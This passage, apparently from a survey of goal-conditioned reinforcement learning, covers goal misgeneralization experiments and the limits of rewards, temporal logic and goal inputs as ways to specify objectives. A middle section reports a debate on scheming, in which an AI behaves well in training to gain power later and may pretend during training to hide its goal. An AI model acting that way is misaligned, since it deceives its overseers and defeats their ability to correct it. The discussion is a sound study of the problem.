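The distinction affects what an engineer should do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. A better model would probably help an agent like Robot A, but an agent with wrong reward estimates would use it to plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

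### How a network can ignore its goal input

A network can ignore its goal input without penalty if something else in training carries the same information. Suppose the corridor robot receives the dock's number, and its camera also sees a lamp that always stands on the dock. The robot heads for a weighted average of the two positions. Every weighting leads to the dock in training, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. If the engineer then puts the dock in cell 8 and the lamp in cell 2, the robot's destination depends on the weighting it learned.

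| Weight on the goal input | Weight on the lamp | Cell the robot heads for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, gives more weight to the stronger signal. If both weights start at zero and the lamp's signal is three times as large, its weight grows three times as fast and multiplies a signal three times as large, so the lamp ends up with nine-tenths of the influence. The robot then heads for 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6. If the lamp and the dock are in different places in a few training episodes, only the first row of the table fits all the data.

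Hindsight relabeling should help for the same reason. It replaces the recorded goal but leaves the camera image unchanged, so the lamp no longer marks the goal. It may help less if the robot always goes to the lamp, because the relabeled goals then all lie along that route.

A policy may also not need a goal input if the state already implies what to do. *VaDar* (2026) compared two policies on a robot task called Tool-Hang. Both were trained with value functions that received subgoals, but only one policy received the subgoals too. The policy without them learned more smoothly and ended with a higher success rate. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses its goal input.

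Some goal-conditioned agents propose their own intermediate targets, and these targets can also be wrong. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that teaching such an agent to judge which targets it can reach reduces both kinds of failure.

### The first demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play simple video games from the screen image. In CoinRun, the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which in training was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often.

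In a maze game, the agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and later went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. It still did this when the cheese's position during training varied within a region around the corner, until that region was quite large. An agent can therefore learn to follow a misleading cue even if the cue isn't perfectly reliable during training.

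A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, which required keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although it needed only half of them.

The fourth agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result and traced it to the color channel of the image that the agent used to detect its target. The training did not determine which channel the agent would use.

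Shah and colleagues extended the idea to other systems, including language models. The table shows which systems in the two studies received an explicit goal.

| System | Explicit goal | What it did in the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues' four game agents | None | Went to the end of the level, the corner or the yellow object, or collected keys |
| Agent that collects apples among monsters | None | Kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone |
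| Agent that chops trees | None | Chopped until almost no trees were left |
| Agent that visits colored spheres in order | None, it had to infer the order | Followed a partner that visited them in the wrong order |
| Gopher, a language model doing arithmetic | Written instructions and ten examples | Asked needless questions |
| InstructGPT, a language model | The user's written question | Gave informative answers to harmful questions |

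The spheres agent is a clear example of an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal. In training, its partner always knew the right order. When it was paired with a partner that didn't, the agent still moved skillfully through the obstacles but scored far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though it could observe its penalties.

An explicit instruction does not always make a model pursue the intended goal. Gopher's prompt included an instruction to give an expression's value once every variable was known, but all ten examples in the prompt involved two unknown variables. When given 6 + 2 to evaluate, Gopher first replied "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues are less sure that InstructGPT's harmful answers show the same problem, because the people who rated its training answers were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred the harmful answers.

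Many of these examples were designed to fail, so they are weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens. They also don't directly test goal-conditioned agents, because none of the reinforcement-learning agents had a separate goal input. But the CoinRun agents could see the coin when they came near it, and they still learned to ignore it. A goal-conditioned network could ignore g in the same way if training never required it to use g.

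More varied training is the standard remedy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two ways to vary training in grid worlds. Training on randomly generated levels still produced goal misgeneralization. Methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust, though they didn't always produce the ideal policy.

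### Predicting which goal an agent will pursue

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue in a new environment. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes toward an object such as a red cross. The 12 training objects combined three colors with four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 trained on one object and then another, with 3 million steps per stage. These agents had no separate goal input.

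To find out what each agent pursued, Brown and Young put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They added two shapes and one color, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs, and gave each agent 100 attempts at each pair. They then gave every object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that a larger gap meant a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the rest, excluding near ties. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required them to be.

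Several features of training shaped these preferences:

- Shape usually mattered more than color, and crosses mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects.
- Preferences from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favored blue objects and diamonds.
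- A shared feature blocked new learning. If both training objects were red, the agent came to value red more and the second object's shape much less than if it had trained on that object alone.

Brown and Young built a small model to predict all this from the training history. It gives each object a value:

V(object) = φ · Sw

Here φ marks the object's color and shape, and w is a list of ten numbers that training changes. S is a table, the same for all agents, that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much of that gain transfers to other features. In the model, training raises the value of the training object to a fixed level, about 1.43. The chance that the agent goes to an object is proportional to e raised to the object's value, and reaching neither object has a value of 0.

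With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, training on a red cross gives a blue cross a value of 0.57 and a red diamond a value of −0.94. In a maze with both, the model predicts that the agent reaches the blue cross 56% of the time, the red diamond 12% and neither 32%.

The model also explains the blocking. Before any training, a red cross has a value of −1.38. Training on a red diamond first raises that value to −0.04, because both objects are red. The second stage then needs to raise it only about half as much, so crosses gain less.

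The researchers added 190 agents that trained with distractor objects present, and fitted the model to all 298. Among pairs that weren't near ties, it predicted the preferred object 88% of the time, or 79% when they counted only episodes that ended at an object. A version that used only the last training object scored 77% and 72%. On Brown and Young's main measure of error, the model closed about four-fifths of the gap between guessing evenly and scores fitted separately to each agent. It did nearly as well on agents left out of the fitting. A version that ignored the order of the stages was almost as accurate, so order accounts for little of the variation overall.

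These results come from one type of network, one learning algorithm and one simple maze, with a single training run per agent. The preference for shape may not carry over, since Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed color. The same ambiguity could affect a goal-conditioned agent that receives a picture of its target. If every red target in training is a cross, the picture could mean either "go to the red object" or "go to the cross", and both readings fit the training data.

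### Whether the goal has its own place in the network

Giving an agent its goal as an input suggests that its network has two parts, one for the skill and one for the goal. The same idea appears in debates about scheming, where an AI system behaves well in training to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes analyses that treat a model's "goal-achieving engine" as "cleanly separable" from its "goal slot", so that changing the goal in the slot would immediately redirect the engine.

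Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this view and regard a goal as a description of behavior. They think a network learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and people may find it useful to summarize those habits as a goal. They also argue that a separate goal slot is inefficient, quoting Beren Millidge's point that a fully flexible network must keep information that is useless for its current goal, while a specialized network can leave it out.

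Even an explicit internal objective might not describe what a system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that generates many surgical plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk of a lawsuit. With enough candidates, it would pick plans that fool the risk predictor, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than look for creative ways to prevent lawsuits.

Critics answered that people seem to have goals that could change while their abilities stayed the same, even if a goal is ultimately a pattern in the brain. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argued that a capable system with almost any goal could perform well in training by pretending, so good behavior wouldn't reveal its goal, but conceded that this is far beyond the CoinRun agents. Another commenter cited CoinRun in support of Belrose and Pope, since a small share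 of randomized levels was enough to teach the intended goal. Belrose later said that the criticism of goal slots was a fallback and that their main argument doesn't depend on it.

Experiments on small agents give some support to both sides. In CoinRun, the agent's value function rated positions beside the end wall highest, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent's policy took it straight through in all 114 trials. An agent with a single goal slot would presumably have stopped at the wall. On the other side, Brown and Young cite earlier work that found "motivational circuits" inside a maze-solving network. The ten numbers Brown and Young use describe behavior well, but that doesn't show that the network stores anything similar.

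Millidge's point about cost has less force for goal-conditioned agents, because they are deliberately rewarded in training for skills that only some goals require. If such an agent's behavior changes to match each new goal g, its goal and skill are separable at the input. How separate they stay inside the network depends partly on its design. A network that takes the state and goal concatenated can mix them from its first layer, while a two-stream network keeps them apart until it combines their embeddings.

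Giving an agent a goal as input also doesn't guarantee that the goal controls its behavior, let alone that it is the agent's final goal. Robot B has such an input and goes to the corner anyway. To find out whether an agent uses its goal, a researcher has to change g while keeping everything else fixed, and then keep g fixed while changing everything that was correlated with it in training.

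## What a goal of reaching a state can and cannot express

A goal-conditioned agent can pursue only the goals its input can describe. For most such agents, a goal is a state to reach, or any state with a certain property. A user may instead want a robot to patrol a building, stay off the stairs or use as little power as possible.

### Ten goals and a million policies

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) represents each task of a goal-conditioned agent as one goal state, so there are as many tasks as states. In a world with ten states and four actions available in each, the agent has ten possible goals and 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies. If it follows one policy per goal, it can use at most ten of those policies. Specifying a goal takes about 3.3 bits of information, while specifying a policy takes 20 bits.

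Goals that name a set of acceptable states help only a little. Ten states have 1,023 non-empty subsets, about one for every thousand policies.

The comparison exaggerates the loss, because many of the million policies differ only in states the agent never visits, and many others send it back and forth. But a reward function can single out any of them by giving a reward of 1 when the agent takes the action that policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some reward function.

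### An action that no single-state goal selects

People would want some of the missing policies. Suppose a robot has one move left and three actions to choose from. It can end up in room x, in room y, or at the bottom of a staircase, z.

| Action | Chance of x | Chance of y | Chance of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| b | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A perfect agent picks a when its goal is x, b when its goal is y, and either a or b when its goal is z. It never picks c, the only action sure to avoid the stairs. If the owner cares only about keeping the robot intact, no single-state goal will produce the right choice.

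The agent can still use its value function to pick c. Adding the values for x and y gives 0.7 for a, 0.7 for b and 1.0 for c. This works because the robot can't end up in both rooms and has no decisions left to make after this one. Given the goal "x or y", the agent would also pick c, if its goal input could describe that goal.

### Why adding the values fails over several steps

Now suppose the robot first chooses between two landings. On landing J it can take only a or b, and on landing K only c. Both routes take two steps, so no discount applies.

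| First move | Value for x | Value for y | Sum | True chance of avoiding z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To J | 0.7, by taking a | 0.7, by taking b | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| To K | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The sum is higher for J, which is the wrong choice. The value for x is correct only if the robot takes a on landing J, and the value for y only if it takes b. It can take only one, so the sum counts successes from two futures that can't both happen. The total of 1.4 is greater than 1, so it isn't a probability.

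Adding values across states is valid when every term assumes the same policy. Jeen gives the formula:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′)

Here M is the successor measure, the discounted count of future visits to each state s′ under one fixed policy, and R(s′) is the reward in s′. If the policy takes a on landing J, the counts are 0.7 for x and 0 for y, which gives the correct total of 0.7. To find the best policy for "x or y", we compare these totals across policies. Adding goal-conditioned values instead picks the best policy for x and the best policy for y separately, then adds their values.

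For the same reason, the value for z fails as a measure of danger. It is calculated for a robot that is trying to fall down the stairs, so every spot near the staircase looks dangerous, even if a careful robot could pass it safely.

### Objectives beyond arrival

Many ordinary objectives concern what happens along the way or how often something happens. Adding information to the state can turn some of these objectives into state-reaching goals. The table shows what this requires for the ten-cell corridor.

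| Kind | Objective | Addition to the state | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | Stay in cells 4 to 6 for 100 steps | A clock, and a flag for having left | 2,020 |
| Avoiding | Reach cell 3 without ever entering cell 10 | A flag for having entered cell 10 | 20 |
| Accumulating | Enter cell 10 at least seven times | A counter from 0 to 7 | 80 |
| Depending on history | Visit cell 3, then cell 8 | A flag for having visited cell 3 | 20 |
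| Depending on the whole history | Repeat the first 20 moves in reverse | All 20 moves | More than 10 million |

These additions don't always capture everything the user wants. Once the robot has entered cell 10, the second goal is out of reach and every action has the same value, so the objective does not favor one violation over fifty.

"As many visits as possible" is harder to express as a goal than "at least seven visits" because it has no target number. The user has to guess one, and if the guess is 12 when the best possible total is 11, the goal gives the robot no reason to prefer 11 visits to none. Bostrom's example of calculating the digits of pi without end is the same kind of objective, since no state completes it.

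Risk is another difficulty. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second averages 5.5, but a cautious person might prefer the first. If a robot's state includes a running total of its earnings, the goal "at least 5" favors the safe policy. However, every total of 5 or more then meets the goal equally well.

Including more detail in the goal can be worthwhile. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) tests agents that infer a goal from an expert's behavior and then pursue it. The experts were simulated ants that had learned to run forward, jump or flip from ordinary reward functions. Agents trained with contrastive RL came closer to the experts' scores than agents trained with two methods designed for general rewards. Their inferred goals included the position of the ant's torso and its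 linear and angular velocity, so "run forward" could become "be in a state with high forward speed". However, a larger goal space also contains more impossible goals, and practicing those can waste training.

### The limits of reward functions

Goals of reaching a state are a small part of what rewards can express, and some agents take a reward function as input instead of a goal. Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward. Tests of this hypothesis usually concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest step.

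For any given policy, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal, so the hypothesis is easy to satisfy if a task only specifies one best policy. But training rarely finds the best policy, so a useful reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. For this reason, most of the formal results define a task as a ranking of policies.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

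Suppose the robot in the corridor may start in any cell, and its owner will accept either "always left" or "always right". If both policies are optimal, a step left and a step right must be equally good in every cell. A robot that shuttles between cells 4 and 5 is then also optimal, so no Markov reward favors the two acceptable policies over all others. Adding the robot's previous move to the state solves the problem, because the reward can then depend on whether the robot repeats that move.

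Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. They applied one to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what a person's preferences must be like for a Markov reward to represent them. The preferences are over histories, or gambles between histories. Four of their conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice by von Neumann and Morgenstern:

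- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles doesn't reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: for any three gambles in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Preferences that meet these conditions have a utility function u, which assigns each history a number. The change in u at each step can then serve as the reward. If u is 3 after four steps and 5 after the fifth, the reward for the fifth step is 2. However, computing this reward may require remembering the whole history, which a limited agent may be unable to do.

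A Markov reward exists only if the preferences meet a fifth condition. Adding the same step to the start of two histories must multiply the gap between their utilities by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step. The one-direction task violates this condition because after a step left, another step left is better than a step right, while after a step right the order is reversed. Multiplying the same gap by factors of zero or more can't make it positive in one case and negative in the other. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five conditions are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward to exist, provided the discount can vary from step to step.

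Objectives that constrain an average can violate independence. For example, a robot might have to deliver as many parcels as possible without using more energy on average than it collects.

| Option | Parcels | Energy balance | After an even mix with the charging option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 0.5 parcels, balance 0.5 |
| Fast | 10 | −1 | 5 parcels, balance 0 |
| Charging | 0 | +1 | Unchanged |

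The fast option breaks the condition by itself, so the careful one is better. After mixing, both meet the condition and the fast option is better.

Penalizing variation violates the fifth condition instead. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If the objective subtracts more than twice the total's variance from its average, the best choice is the opposite of the first result, which makes the total exactly 1. An agent that can't see the first result can't follow this policy. Bowling and colleagues point out that adding the missing information to the state removes the problem.

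Skalse and Abate reach similar conclusions for three families of tasks:

- **Several objectives at once.** A Markov reward can combine them only as a weighted sum. Suppose a robot serves two hospital wards and should maximize the deliveries to whichever ward gets fewer. Five deliveries to each ward is better than ten to one and none to the other. With equal weights the two plans tie, and with unequal weights sending all ten to the favored ward beats an even split.
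- **Caution about risk.** No Markov reward can turn one return into a standard risk-averse version of itself. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5 and requires the match to hold for every conceivable trajectory. In one particular environment, a designer who knows it in detail can sometimes find a reward that works.
- **Keeping options open.** "Always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. In a known building, the designer can list the rooms with a way back and penalize all the others. A new one-way door makes the list wrong, and no single reward expresses the instruction in every environment.

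The last result limits how far a reward function can carry over to new environments. Abel and colleagues similarly prove that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

### Other ways to specify an objective

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to Markov rewards. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 formalisms, or ways of ranking policies. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They settle the question for all 289 ordered pairs. These are four of the most familiar formalisms:

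| Formalism | How it scores a policy | Example of something it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards | Treat any recurring risk, however small, as total failure |
| Reward machine | The same, but rewards can depend on a limited memory of the past | The same |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a statement such as "eventually g" or "never z" is true | Rank three different fixed routes from best to worst |
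| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Care about what happens only in the early steps |

The first limit arises because a tiny change in a policy can only slightly change its discounted score. A robot with a one in a thousand chance of falling into a ditch at every step will almost certainly fall in eventually, so it scores 0 on the statement "never enter the ditch", while a robot that never takes the risk scores 1. Under a discounted reward, the first robot's score approaches the second's as the risk shrinks. Temporal logic has the opposite weakness, because on a fixed route with no randomness a statement is either true or false, so three routes can receive only two different scores.

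The goal of reaching a state g is a simple case of two of these formalisms, since it can be expressed as a Markov reward for arriving at g or, without discounting, as the statement "eventually g".

Even a formalism that can score whole trajectories in any way and averages the scores can't express "make success at least 50% likely, and don't care about anything beyond that". Ranking policies directly can express any objective, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is practical to optimize in general. Their results cover only policies that depend only on the current state, and some would change for agents with memory.

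### Whether complete world-states are enough

One reply to these limits is that a complete description of the world includes records of its past. An odometer records how far the robot has traveled, a log lists its deliveries, and wet footprints show where it walked. So perhaps any objective can be expressed as a goal of reaching a state of the world with the right records.

The reply is correct for yes-or-no conditions on an attempt that ends. If the final state includes a full record of the attempt, "it never entered cell 10" is a property of that state. But the goal must then be a set of states, because a single complete state contains one particular record. A 20-step attempt in the corridor has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of moves, and a goal of reaching one complete state would fix every move. The complete-state goals in benchmarks such as OGBench avoid this only because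 their states leave out most of the past.

Preferences that come in degrees are harder to express as a goal. Suppose a person prefers a guaranteed 5 to a 50% chance of 11, but prefers a 60% chance of 11 to a guaranteed 5. These preferences are reasonable, and utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.55 for 5 and 1 for 11 produce them. No set of acceptable totals can produce both preferences. If the set includes 5, the guaranteed option always succeeds, so the gamble can never beat it. If the set excludes 5, the guaranteed option always fails, so it can never beat the gamble.

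A designer could get around this by adding a final lottery. An attempt that ends with a total of 5 would lead to a state called "win" with probability 0.55, and a total of 11 would always lead there. Maximizing the probability of reaching "win" then maximizes expected utility. But the objective now depends on the environment's transition probabilities, so a user with different preferences would have to change the lottery rather than the goal.

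A goal of reaching a state can't express objectives about probabilities either. The record of one attempt can't show whether the robot's energy use balances on average or whether its chance of success is at least 50%. The reply works better for the ability to return to the start. If the state includes the position of every door, it determines whether the robot can get back, although someone still has to work out which states allow it.

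Complete records would also make learning much harder. Two trips in the data that pass through the same crossing would no longer share a state there, because their records would differ. An agent could stitch the trips together only if its network had learned to ignore the irrelevant parts of the record. Hindsight relabeling would help less too, since each attempt would achieve only its own exact record, which is unlikely to be the goal of any later attempt. Adding a single flag or counter to the state avoids most of these problems, but the designer has to know before training which parts of the past will matter.

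## Richer goal inputs: logical conditions and reward functions

Many objectives can't be expressed as a single goal state, so researchers have built agents that take a logical formula or a whole reward function as input. These agents can't train on every possible objective, so the most informative test is how well they do on objectives they didn't see in training.

### Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not"

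Suppose a robot has learned to go to either of the top rooms in a four-room building, and separately to go to either of the left rooms. Now it must go to the room that is both top and left. Its two ordinary value functions don't contain enough information to find that room, because each gives only the value of the best room for its own task, which may be the top right room for one and the bottom left room for the other.

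Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by learning a separate value for every place where the robot could finish, with a large penalty for finishing anywhere else. They can then combine tasks place by place:

- "Or" takes the larger of the two values.
- "And" takes the smaller.
- "Not" adds the value the place would have if every place were wanted to the value it would have if none were, then subtracts its current value.

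In the table, each step costs 0.1, finishing in a wanted room pays 2, and finishing in an unwanted room costs another 0.1.

| Final room | Steps away | Top | Left | Top and left | Top or left | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Top right | 3 | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Bottom left | 5 | −0.6 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| Bottom right | 6 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 1.4 |

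The robot heads for the room with the highest value in the relevant column. For "top and left" that is the top left room, and for "neither" it is the bottom right room, which neither original task rewarded. In this building, the two learned tasks can be combined in 16 ways, one for each possible set of acceptable rooms.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the combined values are optimal under strong assumptions. All tasks must share the same states, actions and dynamics, each action must have one fixed result, and rewards may differ only in the states where an episode can end. This rules out objectives about the route, such as staying off the stairs. The full algebra also allows only two final rewards, one for wanted outcomes and one for unwanted outcomes.

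They also tried the method in a video game with screen images as input. The agent first learned two tasks, collecting blue objects and collecting squares. Without further training, it could then collect objects that were blue or square, objects that were both, and objects that were one but not the other.

Each row of the table contains only two different numbers, one for when the room is wanted and one for when it isn't. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that this always holds under the algebra's assumptions. An agent therefore needs to learn only two functions, however many goals there are. It can apply the logic to the set of goals and look up the right number for each goal. In the paper's experiments, learning extra base tasks did not improve final performance.

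An agent that uses the algebra thus resembles an ordinary goal-conditioned agent. It first learns to reach every goal individually. A new formula then specifies which of these learned goals are acceptable, and the agent heads for the one that is easiest to reach.

The method fails when outcomes are random. In the previous section's staircase example, taking the larger of the values for x and y gives 0.7 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.5 for c, so a robot told to reach "x or y" never picks c, the only action certain to succeed. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in some environments every nonempty set of goals has a different best action, and 16 goals have 65,535 such sets.

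The damage may be small in practice. In a 16-room world where a robot's moves sometimes slipped, the composed policies stayed close to optimal at low slip rates and fell further below it as the rate rose toward one in two. The version that works on goal sets stayed closer to optimal than the original algebra, probably because it doesn't pass errors through a chain of operations.

### Instructions with an order

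Linear temporal logic adds time to "and", "or" and "not", with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". The statements concern propositions, which are facts about the current state such as "the robot is in the blue zone". Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, trained agents that can take formulas of this kind without having seen any formula in training. At test time the agent follows four steps:

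1. A standard algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how much of the instruction the agent has completed.
2. A search lists the ways through the automaton that satisfy the formula. Each becomes a sequence of stages, and each stage has something to reach and something to avoid.
3. The agent's value function estimates how likely it is to complete each sequence from the current state, and the agent takes the most promising one.
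4. The policy, which receives the state and the whole sequence, acts until the automaton changes state. Then step 3 repeats.

For the goal "reach green or yellow, and never touch blue", the search produces one sequence ending at green and one ending at yellow. If blue zones surround the green one, the value function should assign a higher value to the yellow sequence.

In training, the agent practices random sequences, starting with short ones. It earns 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. In a 7 × 7 grid of letters, no training sequence had more than three stages. Jackermeier and Abate then tested much longer ones:

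| Method | 12 letters in order | 6 letters in order, avoiding another letter at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action, which reads the formula's structure directly | 89% | 13% |
| GCRL-LTL, which chains single-proposition goals | 93% | 62% |
| DeepLTL | 98% | 95% |

Longer sequences are not very novel here, because they consist of short stretches that resemble the training sequences. On 16 more complicated formulas in three environments, DeepLTL succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. It also succeeded 98% of the time on a formula with 11 different letters, whose automaton had 656 states.

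A shorter formula was harder. DeepLTL reached only 82% when it had to avoid five letters on the way to a sixth. Jackermeier and Abate attribute this to the number of letters to avoid. The training may also have contributed, since none of its stages had more than three things to avoid.

Agents do much better when they consider prohibitions while choosing a plan. In one layout designed so that the obvious zone was dangerous to reach, DeepLTL, which considers prohibitions when planning, succeeded in 80% of attempts, while GCRL-LTL, which ignores them at that stage, succeeded in 9%.

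Formulas can also describe objectives that never end. A simulated robot told to keep visiting blue and green zones in turn completed about 4.2 rounds per episode with DeepLTL and 3.1 with GCRL-LTL.

### New combinations of facts

DeepLTL describes each stage of a task by listing every acceptable combination of propositions. If a stage requires a and forbids c, and b and d don't matter, the list has four entries: a alone, a with b, a with d, and a with both. The lists grow quickly as propositions are added, and the policy may receive combinations it did not see in training.

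Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, replace the list with the shortest equivalent formula, here "a and not c". Their agent, StructLTL, learns an embedding for each proposition and combines the embeddings according to the formula's structure.

The experiments used a simulated warehouse where a robot carries crates and vases between regions. Training included combinations of at most two propositions, and the six test tasks required three at once. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of attempts. DeepLTL succeeded in 70% to 78% on three of the tasks and 4% to 12% on the other three. Both methods had seen the individual propositions in training, so the difference comes from how the network represents their combination.

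A second experiment tested whether agents plan ahead. In a world of colored zones, entering a purple zone made every green zone disappear. On three tasks where this mattered, StructLTL succeeded 92% to 94% of the time, while GenZ-LTL, a method that considers only the next subgoal, succeeded 49% to 65% of the time. When GenZ-LTL succeeded, it took fewer steps than StructLTL.

All these agents rely on a fixed vocabulary of propositions. Someone must choose them before training and supply a function that determines which are true in each state, so a robot trained on four colors can't receive an instruction about a fifth. When Jackermeier and Abate enlarged the vocabulary by raising the number of colored regions from 8 to 20, performance generally fell and varied more between runs. They explain that an agent sometimes fails to learn one proposition in training and then fails every instruction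 that includes it.

### Games the agent had never played

An earlier project at DeepMind varied the environment as well as the objective. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D space in which a program generates the worlds and the multiplayer games played in them. The researchers trained successive populations of agents, each of which began by learning from the best agent in the previous population. They tested the agents on games and worlds held out from training.

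They report that the agents failed catastrophically on only a small percentage of the held-out tasks, and that humans could not do those tasks either. This breadth is impressive, but an agent can avoid catastrophic failure without playing well, and the held-out games came from the same generator as the training games. The researchers also found that, with a little further training, the agents could adapt to some complex tasks outside the training distribution.

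### From future visits to the value of any reward

A reward function is a more general input than a list of goals, since it can give every state its own worth. Written out in full, the value of an action under a fixed policy is

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + … ]

Here s₁ is the state the action leads to, and R is the reward for arriving in a state. Each visit to a state s′ at step t contributes γ^(t−1) R(s′). Collecting the contributions state by state, instead of step by step, gives

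Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′), where M(s, a, s′) = Σ γ^(t−1) P(sₜ = s′ | s, a)

The first sum runs over states and the second over time steps. M is the successor measure from the previous section.

Suppose the corridor robot always goes right and stays in cell 10 when it arrives. If it steps right from cell 8, it visits cell 9 once, with weight 1, and cell 10 at every later step, with weights 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which add up to 9. With a reward of 2 in cell 9 and 1 in cell 10, the step has a value of 2 + 9 = 11. If the reward in cell 9 is −1 instead, the value is 8. The weights don't depend on the reward, so the robot can evaluate this policy under any reward without further experience.

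But these are all values of a policy that moves right. To find a good policy for a new reward, the agent needs counts for many policies and a way to choose among them.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof trace the development of such agents through successor features (Barreto and colleagues, 2017) and universal successor features (Borsa and colleagues, 2019). Successor features replace the count for every state with discounted totals of a few features, such as speed and power use. If an action leads to a total speed of 20 and a total power use of 12, and the reward is speed minus half of power use, the action's value is 20 − 6 = 14. The weights (1, −0.5) describe the task. Universal successor features use a UVFA-style network to predict these totals for a range of policies, but they can only express rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features.

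### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier designed forward-backward (FB) representations to learn the features as well. A backward network B turns each state into a list of d numbers. A forward network F takes a state, an action and a task vector w, which also has d numbers, and outputs another list of the same length. The method works as follows:

1. Each task vector w stands for a policy, which always takes the action with the largest dot product F(s, a, w) · w.
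2. Training adjusts the networks until F(s, a, w) · B(s′) equals M(s, a, s′), the visits to s′ under that policy.
3. When a user supplies a reward function, the agent computes its task vector, w = Σ R(s′) B(s′).
4. The agent then follows the policy that w stands for.

Substituting the formula for w into the dot product from step 1 turns F(s, a, w) · w into Σ F(s, a, w) · B(s′) R(s′). This equals Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′), which is the policy's own Q-value. The policy therefore always takes the action with the highest Q-value under its own Q-function, so by the Bellman equation it is optimal for that reward.

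The networks can be trained without rewards. The discounted count of visits that follow an action equals one visit to the next state plus γ times the discounted count from there, so the networks can learn by bootstrapping from recorded transitions and randomly drawn task vectors.

Summing over every state is impractical in a large world, so the user labels a sample of recorded states with rewards, and the agent averages reward times embedding over the sample. For this average to be correct, F · B must equal M divided by the frequency of s′ in the data. Contrastive RL learns the logarithm of a similar ratio for the policy that collected its data.

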